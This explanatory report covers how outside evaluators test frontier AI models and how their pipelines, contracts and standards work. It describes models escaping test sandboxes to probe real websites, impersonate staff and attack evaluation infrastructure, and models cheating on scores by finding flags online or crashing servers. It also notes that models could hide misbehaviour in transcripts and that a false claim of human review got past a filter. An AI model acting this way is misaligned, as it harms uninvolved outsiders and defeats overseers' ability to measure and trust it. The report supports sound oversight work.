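# Outside evaluators of AI models: how they are contracted, checked and held responsible

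## What an evaluation pipeline is and who runs each part

In outside evaluation, organisations other than an AI model's developer test the model, usually shortly before its release. The developer is the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. There are few outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and a handful of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits, and Irregular is a security company that builds simulated networks for models to attack.

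An evaluation pipeline is everything a test of this kind needs, from access to the model to the reported result. It gives the model its task, runs the commands the model writes, keeps those commands away from real systems, records them and turns the record into a score. The developer, the outside evaluator and infrastructure providers (suppliers of cloud machines, sandbox software or benchmark code) may each run a part of the pipeline, and often none of them controls the whole.

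In summer 2026 several test environments failed to keep models away from real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describe. Some environments had an internet connection by mistake, models broke out of another through a software flaw, and AISI's evaluators had allowed internet access on purpose.

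### Why developers test models, and why outsiders do some of it

Developers test before release because they do not yet know what a new model can do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains how the results affect release decisions. If a model is very good at hacking, or at biology that could help someone build a weapon, the developer can make the public version refuse certain requests. If it lies, or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose this or postpone the release. The developer then fixes what it can and tests again.

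Developers do much of this testing themselves. They bring in outsiders partly for variety. Anthropic, for example, says its partners offer more diverse scenarios than it could build alone. Developers also want a check, because a company that grades its own model has an interest in the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes external assessment as a way for independent people to verify or challenge the company's view of the risk. How much they can verify depends on what the company lets them see. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), wider access helps evaluators avoid false negatives, meaning tests that miss a dangerous ability the model has, and gives governments and customers more reason to trust the result.

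### One run, from the model to the score

A capture-the-flag exercise is a common way to measure hacking ability. The evaluator hides a secret piece of text, the flag, in a simulated computer system, and the model must break in and retrieve it. One attempt at one task is a run. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic (2026). According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a typical pre-release job involves thousands of simulations or more, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours.

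The developer normally keeps the model on its own machines, and the evaluator's software sends text to it through an interface (an API) and gets text back. The developer largely decides what else the evaluator receives. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the test software and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). Limited access can restrict what an evaluator analyses. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of written reasoning because the institute did not have full access to those models' reasoning.

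The developer also decides whether evaluators get the model with its filters on. Public versions run behind classifiers, which are filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block misuse such as writing malware. With these on, a low score might mean only that the classifiers worked. To measure the model's full ability, evaluators ask for reduced safeguards, a configuration with the misuse filters off. The model may still have its safety training, as Anthropic's did, but nothing outside the model blocks a harmful command before it runs.

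The remaining safeguard is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anything else. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Hacking tests put unusual strain on that layer because they reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and because evaluators repeat them often. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 independent runs would have about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one incident (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

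Next, either the developer or the evaluator writes the prompt. On the platform that Irregular describes, the model gets a goal, details of the environment and instructions for its tools, and has a limited number of interactions to succeed. The prompt is also the place to state the scope, meaning which systems the model may touch and which actions it may take. When one party writes the prompt and the other builds the environment, the prompt can describe the environment wrongly. In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was set up in a way that gave it access. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope.

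The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools and records what it does. AISI publishes a widely used open-source harness called Inspect. Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox. When the model requests a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox to be executed, then returns the output to the model, which decides on its next command. "Escape" here means that the model's commands take effect outside the sandbox; the model need not copy itself anywhere. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this separation as a security benefit but warns that an agent might still attack Inspect's own code through the channel connecting it to the sandbox. AISI reports that METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect and that Apollo Research has replaced its own framework with it, so a serious defect in Inspect could presumably affect several evaluators at once.

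For the sandbox, AISI's protocol covers how far to restrict the tools the model can use, how to stop it from compromising the host (the machine on which the sandbox runs), and what it can reach over the network. These choices depend on the test. AISI supplies containers, a light form of isolation, for getting started, and virtual machines, which imitate a whole separate computer, for high-risk work. The evaluator usually assembles the sandbox, largely from parts made by infrastructure providers, and a flaw in one of those parts can let the model escape. The simulated system inside the sandbox can also be faulty. If a target machine is offline, for example, the task may have no solution, so Anthropic now asks partners to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable. *Inspect Cyber*, AISI's software package for building such tests, also includes checking solvability among its good practices.

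The harness needs a connection to the model, but the simulated targets need nothing from outside the sandbox. Evaluators open the network anyway. AISI wanted agents to download tools as a human attacker would, and Irregular argues that some threat scenarios are unrealistic without the internet. One compromise is a package proxy, a server that fetches software libraries so that the sandbox needs no general connection. But the model can attack the proxy, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in one, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Depending on the arrangement, the developer, the evaluator or a cloud company may control the network settings, so a customer can agree every detail of a test's scope and still depend on settings it cannot check.

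While the model works, a monitor should watch for actions outside the scope. The monitor can be a person but is more often a program. The evaluator can see the sandbox and its traffic, and the developer may see what passes through its interface. Monitoring a hacking test is hard because almost everything in it looks like an attack. Irregular reports that existing tools flag most of the model's legitimate actions, and that the incidents usually came late, after hundreds of turns. Asking the model about its own conduct is no substitute for monitoring, since models in AISI's experiments described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

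A run's transcript records the model's written reasoning, its actions and the results returned to it. Whoever operates the harness normally holds the transcript, while a cloud provider may hold the network logs, and an investigator needs both to establish what the run touched. The model under investigation wrote much of the transcript, which weakens it as evidence. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, concludes that reviewers should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as critical to security. He adds that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they have done.

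Irregular then scores the run, counting it as a success if the flag, a string that nobody could guess, appears anywhere in the model's shell commands, their output or the model's own text. This rule needs no human judgement, but it establishes only that the model has the string, not how the model got it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report what CAISI found when it searched its old transcripts for illegitimate successes. Some models had looked up published solutions online. Others, told to exploit a particular vulnerability, had instead overwhelmed the server until it stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this as a success. On the benchmark with the server attacks, at least 4.8 per cent of logs contained a success due to cheating; on two other benchmarks, the figures were 0.3 per cent or lower for each type of cheating. CAISI also found that someone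 had left a flag in a configuration file that agents could open.

A developer may be able to block publication of an evaluator's findings, even if they are correct. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

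### Two kinds of harm from a faulty pipeline

A fault in the evaluation pipeline can harm an affected outsider, a person or organisation that has no part in the test but whose systems or data the test reaches. An affected outsider has not agreed to the test and has probably never heard of it. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) is Epoch AI's account of being in this position. Agents in an evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.

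A fault can also give a wrong result on which a release decision rests. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide the error can be. METR estimates a "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
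|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

The 95 per cent interval around the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That judgment may well have been right, but it meant the outside check relied partly on the developer's own evidence.

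Errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. If a task is unsolvable, the model fails it, and a developer that trusts the score may release the model with too few safeguards.

A single fault can both invalidate a result and lead a model to attack real systems. AISI once ran a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, so failing it would not have been evidence of the model's skill. While looking for another way to the answer, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage. An open internet connection carries both risks too, because a model can use it to look up the flag or to attack a stranger.

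Cutting the internet connection deals with both of those risks, but the model may then score below what it could do for real attackers, who use the internet. Evaluators disagree mostly about when that loss of realism is serious enough to justify the danger to outsiders. For most tests it probably is not, and whoever wants the connection open should have to justify it, as AISI now accepts.

### Competence, independence and the safety of the environment

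Someone who relies on an outside evaluation may want assurance, which is evidence that a claim is true, checked by someone other than the party making the claim. There are at least three claims to check: that the evaluator is competent, that it is independent of the developer, and that its test environment is safe.

Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. AISI is a government institute with long experience of testing models, but agents in its environment tried to deceive real people. A perfectly sealed sandbox doesn't help if the developer can stop the evaluator from publishing.

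Competence is the easiest of the three to certify in general terms. An authorised body can examine an evaluator's methods and staff and grant accreditation, which formally recognises that the evaluator is competent to do a particular kind of test. Judging independence requires examining contracts, money and personal ties. METR does not take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to non-public models and free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, as NPR reports.

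The safety of an environment is harder to establish once and for all, because evaluators alter settings between tests and the outside world changes too. Irregular points out that a company name invented for an exercise can later match a real web address, since people constantly register new ones. A check made when the exercise was built would not catch this, so Irregular now wants to revalidate its evaluations before each run.

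## How developers engaged outside evaluators up to 2025

From 2023 to 2025, developers engaged outside evaluators in four main ways: paid work by individual experts, early access for nonprofits, agreements with government institutes, and contracts with testing companies. All were voluntary, so developers decided whom to admit and on what terms.

### Individual experts

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's use of outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Red teamers attack a model to find its flaws. In 2023 OpenAI advertised for a standing pool of them. According to OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, the company paid members for each project, and a member might work as little as five hours a year. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and some projects could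 stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI published many of the findings itself, often in system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models.

OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 red teamers from 29 countries had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024.

The version a tester gets affects what the test can find. Testing a version without safety measures can reveal risks early, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that the results may be out of date by release and that an unfinished model may be less capable than the final one. Testing the released product avoids both problems, but by then the public has it too. OpenAI's staff generally chose an initial set of risks to examine, which the outside experts then refined or broadened. OpenAI gained a wide range of expertise, but the public learned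 mostly what OpenAI chose to report.

### Nonprofits with early access

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, when it was still a team at the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI provided several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer inputs. The testers also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), which might have brought out more ability. They worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to share their findings outside the companies, and had no formal assurance that the findings would affect a release. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes the tests as informal pilots and asks people not to call them audits.

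Testing later became more regular, and METR began to publish detailed reports. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports from August 2024 to November 2025 that involved a partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. Three more covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, with no company involvement. METR did not need permission because anyone can download those models. METR takes no payment from developers. It is funded mainly by donations, which it refuses even from employees of the leading AI companies.

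Outside evaluators could face tight schedules, as METR did in its two-week evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of the model, on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI confirmed that the second was final. A day later OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

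METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training had given the model an incentive to hide its reasoning and whether OpenAI knew of evidence against METR's results. METR relied on the answers without verifying them.

OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, as it did with the GPT-5.6 Sol report the following year. Lucas Sato of METR has said that after a similar review of its earlier GPT-5 report, METR removed details of the question list, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. There is no sign here that OpenAI used its veto to hide bad news. But METR had no guarantee that it would see the next model. In December 2025 METR still stated on its home page that it had no formal arrangements that included commitments to give it access.

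### Government institutes

In 2024 the UK's AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its US counterpart. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argues that AISI probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That is a guess based on Anthropic's silence, but the underlying worry is sound, because users with more time and newer techniques might draw out abilities that the evaluator missed.

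In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on safety. The announcement doesn't specify a minimum testing period or any terms for payment, publication or vetoes.

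By 2025 the institutes had much deeper access, at least to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave them models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, documents on how its filters worked, and the scores the filters assigned to each request. The testers found that a false claim of human review could get a harmful request past an early filter. They also built a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response.

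According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, AISI and Apollo Research still had less than a week each to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025.

### Testing companies

OpenAI had Pattern Labs, which later renamed itself Irregular, test how well its o3 model could evade detection, attack a simulated network and exploit vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before o3's release was between two and three weeks. The most permissive version it offered was "helpful-only", with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. Of the other two companies in the same set of answers, xAI and Zhipu AI, one had commissioned no outside testing before release and the other would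 not name its testers.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). If so, the terms avoid the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI. OpenAI reviewed Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 before Irregular published it. OpenAI also made the final decision about what its system cards included from evaluators' reports.

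Scale AI, a company that runs model evaluations, agreed to develop tests jointly with the US institute. A developer could then have Scale test its model and choose whether to share the results with the government. This arrangement spared the government the cost of building its own testing facilities, but it let developers withhold bad results.

### The proposed Access Levels

"Outside evaluation" could therefore mean a few days with a chatbot or months of work on its safeguards. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three Access Levels to make such differences explicit. The levels combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and draw on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

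| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers and written reasoning, with filters on or off; checkpoints and helpful-only versions; basic facts about training and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses; often, whether the model failed a task or refused it | With high confidence, that the model has no further dangerous abilities or hidden backdoors, because nobody can try every input |
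| AL2, "grey-box" | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word, filter responses and the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | A more reliable upper limit on ability; more precise scores; specific weaknesses in the filters | How the model produces its behaviour internally |
| AL3, "white-box" | AL2, plus the model's internal computations and the means to alter them, direct access to the filters and full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | Some behaviours that ordinary questioning misses; whether the developer's reported results hold up | Proof that no dangerous ability exists |

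The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. Its case for AL3 relies on research on openly available models, because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed ones.

The arrangements of 2025 met these levels unevenly. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, well short of the 20 business days set for the lowest level, while the government institutes received filter scores, which belong to AL2. The paper allows for such mixtures, which a single label for an evaluation would hide. It also warns that one kind of access cannot simply replace another. For instance, an evaluator with one week may not have time to use the extra information that a developer provides.

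### Safe harbors for testers without a contract

Researchers without an invitation could test only released products, and the terms of service often forbade such testing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that the terms for popular models prohibited jailbreaking them or otherwise bypassing their safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could plagiarise.

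Lawsuits were a more distant threat. US law lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) and over circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works (section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act). Longpre and colleagues point to the use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against security researchers. Their closest AI example is from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged in its defence that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

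Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two safe harbors, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*. Developers had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged that few developers had done so.

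An obvious objection is that an attacker could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a company has to decide quickly whether to cut off a suspicious user. They therefore propose a different approach for accounts, in which universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance or companies offer a transparent appeal. They also insist that companies must not be the sole judges of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. Even a generous promise from a company cannot prevent a criminal prosecution.

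Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton held an online workshop on outside evaluation of AI models with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in October 2024. According to Ruth Appel's blog post about the workshop, many speakers wanted stronger legal and technical protection, more standardized and better coordinated evaluation, and shared terminology. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that someone who finds a flaw in a model often does not know whom to tell, because the flaw may affect every company that builds on the model. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, and on what subjects. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council wanted legal protections for security research to also cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs (Freedom to Tinker).

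Developers have granted parts of the 2024 safe harbor proposal. After reading a draft, OpenAI widened its own safe harbor to cover "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Safe harbors usually cover only security research, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* names Cohere as another exception. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models (OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*). Its later reward scheme (OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*) accepts reports of AI-specific problems, such as hidden text that takes control of a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. These measures help, but OpenAI still chooses which applicants get early access and which flaws qualify for a reward.

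### What the agreements protected

The published terms mainly covered publication and confidentiality. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, evaluators could publish non-commercial research, but only with the company's written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. One excerpt made an exception for research on the public version of a model. Evaluators also had to take reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised use or disclosure of confidential information.

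Evaluators also needed to keep their tests confidential, since a test loses its value if the developer can train a model on it. OpenAI offered some evaluators "zero data retention", under which it would keep no record of their tests. METR could not use this option when it examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning.

None of the excerpts covers the safety of the environment in which an evaluator runs a model's commands, or who must act if those commands reach an outsider. OpenAI published only excerpts, so the full contracts may have covered these issues. The Future of Life Institute's questions about outside testing covered access, time, publication, usage limits and record-keeping, but not these issues. *Expanding External Access* discusses security at length, but the risks it covers are leaks of the developer's secrets and misuse by a dishonest evaluator.

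Evaluators' own published policies had a similar focus. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, and live practice in deflecting sensitive questions. The nonprofit also restricts which programs can run on staff computers, watches its logs for compromised accounts, and holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at a given date. These measures protect against intruders and leaks. The post does not mention containing a model under test, but because it is about confidentiality, the omission is weak evidence of how METR ran its sandboxes.

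The safe harbor proposal by Longpre and colleagues comes closest to a rule protecting people outside the evaluation. It would require researchers to test only systems within scope, and to avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or violating anyone's privacy. But Longpre and colleagues wrote these duties for people testing released products. When an evaluator runs an autonomous agent for hours, the agent can break these duties even if the evaluator intends to follow them all, unless the environment prevents it.

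The gap probably seemed less serious while models were less capable. In November 2025 METR thought it very unlikely that OpenAI's agents over the next six months could acquire and defend the resources they would need to survive on their own. It noted that earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. But a model could break into a poorly protected website without being able to survive on its own.

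## Standards for evaluators and test environments before July 2026

By mid-2026 a developer could ask an outside evaluator to meet published standards as well as sign a confidentiality agreement. International standards for testing laboratories, inspection and information security had existed for years, and from 2025 evaluators and researchers published several specifically for AI. These standards bound an evaluator only if a law, a customer or a contract required it. They also support different claims. For example, meeting a laboratory standard is evidence of competence, while a security certificate is mainly evidence that the evaluator can protect confidential information.

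### Certification, accreditation and attestation

Certification is an outside body's statement that a product, a person or an organisation's management system meets a standard. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and A2LA in the United States, accredit organisations as competent to test, inspect or certify. A firm that certifies an evaluator's security management should itself be accredited to do so. A testing laboratory can apply for accreditation directly.

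Attestation has a wider meaning. In accounting, it is an accountant's report on a claim by the client's management. SOC 2, the security report that METR holds, is strictly an attestation, though people commonly call it a certification. Writers on AI also use the word for a company's statements about itself. For example, at the lowest level of audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, the auditor receives the developer's own "attestations about training processes". It therefore matters who made an attestation and who checked it.

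All three can apply to an evaluator's organisation and procedures, but they do not certify that a model is safe. The UK AISI considers the science too new for independent evaluations to give confident assurance of a model's safety, although it values them as a check on what companies claim.

### Testing laboratories and inspection bodies

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, comes closest to a general test of an evaluator's competence. Assessors from an accreditation body read the laboratory's records, watch its staff carry out tests, and check how it validated its methods and estimated the uncertainty of its results. Where suitable exercises exist, the laboratory also takes part in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare their results.

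For a capture-the-flag exercise, an assessor might check that the evaluator recorded the exact model version, prompt and harness settings, and that it investigated suspicious successes. The standard also has rules on impartiality, confidentiality and reports. A company's in-house laboratory can still be accredited if it manages the pressures on its staff, because the impartiality rules do not require it to be a separate organisation.

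Accreditation covers only the kinds of test in the laboratory's stated scope, and in mid-2026 there was little agreement on what an AI test should look like. ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI, was still a proposal in April, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, was open for comment until the end of March. The draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured and stable tasks and warns that they work less well for changing ones, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (2026). A task in which an agent spends a day attacking a simulated network is closer to the changing kind. A group of government AI institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators only in July, the UK AISI reported.

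The people and institutions needed for accreditation were also scarce. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) still described accreditation and standards bodies for AI evaluation as being at an early stage in November 2026. They proposed proficiency tests for individual evaluators, modelled on those for forensic laboratories. They also argued that findings about one version of a model should not be applied to an updated version without review, so even an accredited laboratory would have to keep testing.

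ISO/IEC 17025's requirements for the laboratory's environment protect the validity of results. Facilities must suit the work and must not invalidate the results, and if the work goes wrong, the laboratory may have to notify its customer. The 2005 edition stated that it did not cover safety requirements on the operation of laboratories. The 2017 edition dropped that statement but added no safety rules. An assessor might well catch an accidental internet connection, since it could invalidate the score, but would have less reason to object to one that the evaluator had deliberately opened and documented.

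ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, in which a person examines a product, process or installation and judges whether it meets requirements. An inspector relies more on professional judgement than a laboratory does, so the standard might suit an organisation that reviews a developer's safeguards rather than one that runs thousands of automated tests. Assessors examine the inspectors' qualifications, procedures and records, and how they reach decisions.

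The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 distinguishes three types of inspection body by independence. Type A bodies must be independent of the parties involved and may not design, make, sell or use the things they inspect. Type B bodies are separate units that inspect only for their own parent organisation. Type C bodies may be involved in designing or supplying what they inspect, provided they separate the two jobs. Because "accredited to ISO/IEC 17020" could mean any of these types, a developer that wants an independent inspector should ask for Type A.

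The same edition requires an inspection body to have written instructions for safe inspections, and insurance or reserves to cover liabilities from its operations. Both would help someone whose website a test had damaged. But these are general duties and include no technical requirements for isolating an AI agent.

### Management systems and information security

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An auditor reads the AI policy and risk assessments, interviews staff, and looks for evidence that managers review the management system and correct failures.

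An evaluator that uses AI agents could hold this certificate, and its impact assessment could cover what happens if an agent leaves the sandbox. But the certificate applies to the management system, so it does not show that a particular sandbox works, that a model is safe or that a hacking score is accurate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. An accreditation body checks whether the certifier has suitable auditors and plans enough time for each audit. A company that tests models would not normally need to meet ISO/IEC 42006 itself. Developers would mainly use the standard to judge whether to trust another organization's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

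ISO/IEC 27001 concerns the security of an organisation's information. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them and chooses controls. It must compare its chosen controls with the 93 listed in the 2022 edition and justify any it leaves out. The list includes separating networks, and keeping development, test and production environments apart. An auditor examines the organisation's reasoning and samples evidence that the controls operate.

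This could help with containment if the certificate covers the evaluator's sandboxes and the evaluator has treated a model's escape as a risk. But a certificate could also cover an office network and leave out the cloud account where the models run, so a developer would have to read its scope and list of controls. Even then, a yearly audit would probably miss a change made between two tests.

SOC 2 is an American reporting framework for service companies. An accountant examines a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The report contains a description of the system and the accountant's opinion. A Type I report, such as METR's, covers only the design of the controls. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months, and lists the accountant's tests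 and any exceptions found.

A Type II report from METR would therefore be better evidence than a Type I report that its staff followed the controls. Neither type of report covers whether an evaluator's conclusions about a model are correct, and neither is designed to show whether an agent can attack an uninvolved third party.

### AEF-1 and the evaluator's independence

The standards specific to AI come largely from people who run or study evaluations. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example. They know the work first-hand, but they also have an interest in rules their own organisations can meet.

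Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the relationship between an evaluator and the company whose system it tests. Kalkar and colleagues draw on it to describe two common access problems: developers withhold details about their models, and deadlines are too short for a confident assessment.

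The independence clauses bar the developer from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including relevant shareholdings, and must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, so it provides assurance only if someone else verifies the answers. The standard was already in use by May 2026, when METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it had completed the checklist.

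*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the questions miss ordinary conflicts. The employment question covers only simultaneous work, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points to a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was credited in the May report, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

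He also notes that the ban on controlling an evaluator applies to the developer under test but not expressly to its competitors. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking that clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake that OpenAI held. No prompt in the checklist would reveal that an evaluator's sister holds shares in the developer, or that the evaluator fears losing access to the next model after a critical report.

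AEF-1 partly addresses this. Its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts covers a job offer, and a careful evaluator would report one. But a customer who reads only a column of "no" answers could miss the offer, so a developer relying on AEF-1 would benefit from adding questions about the past few years and about competitors. The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further on ownership, asking in its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that no frontier AI company own or govern an evaluator working inside a developer.

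### AVERI's assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's safety and security. An AAL indicates how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusion, and it depends on time and methods as well as access. The Access Levels in *Expanding External Access*, by contrast, describe what an evaluator receives.

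| Level | Length and typical access | What the audit can support | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several model versions through an interface, filters on or off, limited internal information | Conclusions mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on the company's statements | Possible; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, staff interviews, past incidents | Conclusions about one or more systems and wider company practices, with some of the company's own tests repeated | Expected in early to mid-2026, with investment |
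| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, more continuous monitoring, authority to examine any area of concern | Much greater confidence, including about subtle errors and possible deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification of systems, computing hardware and governance | Ruling out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

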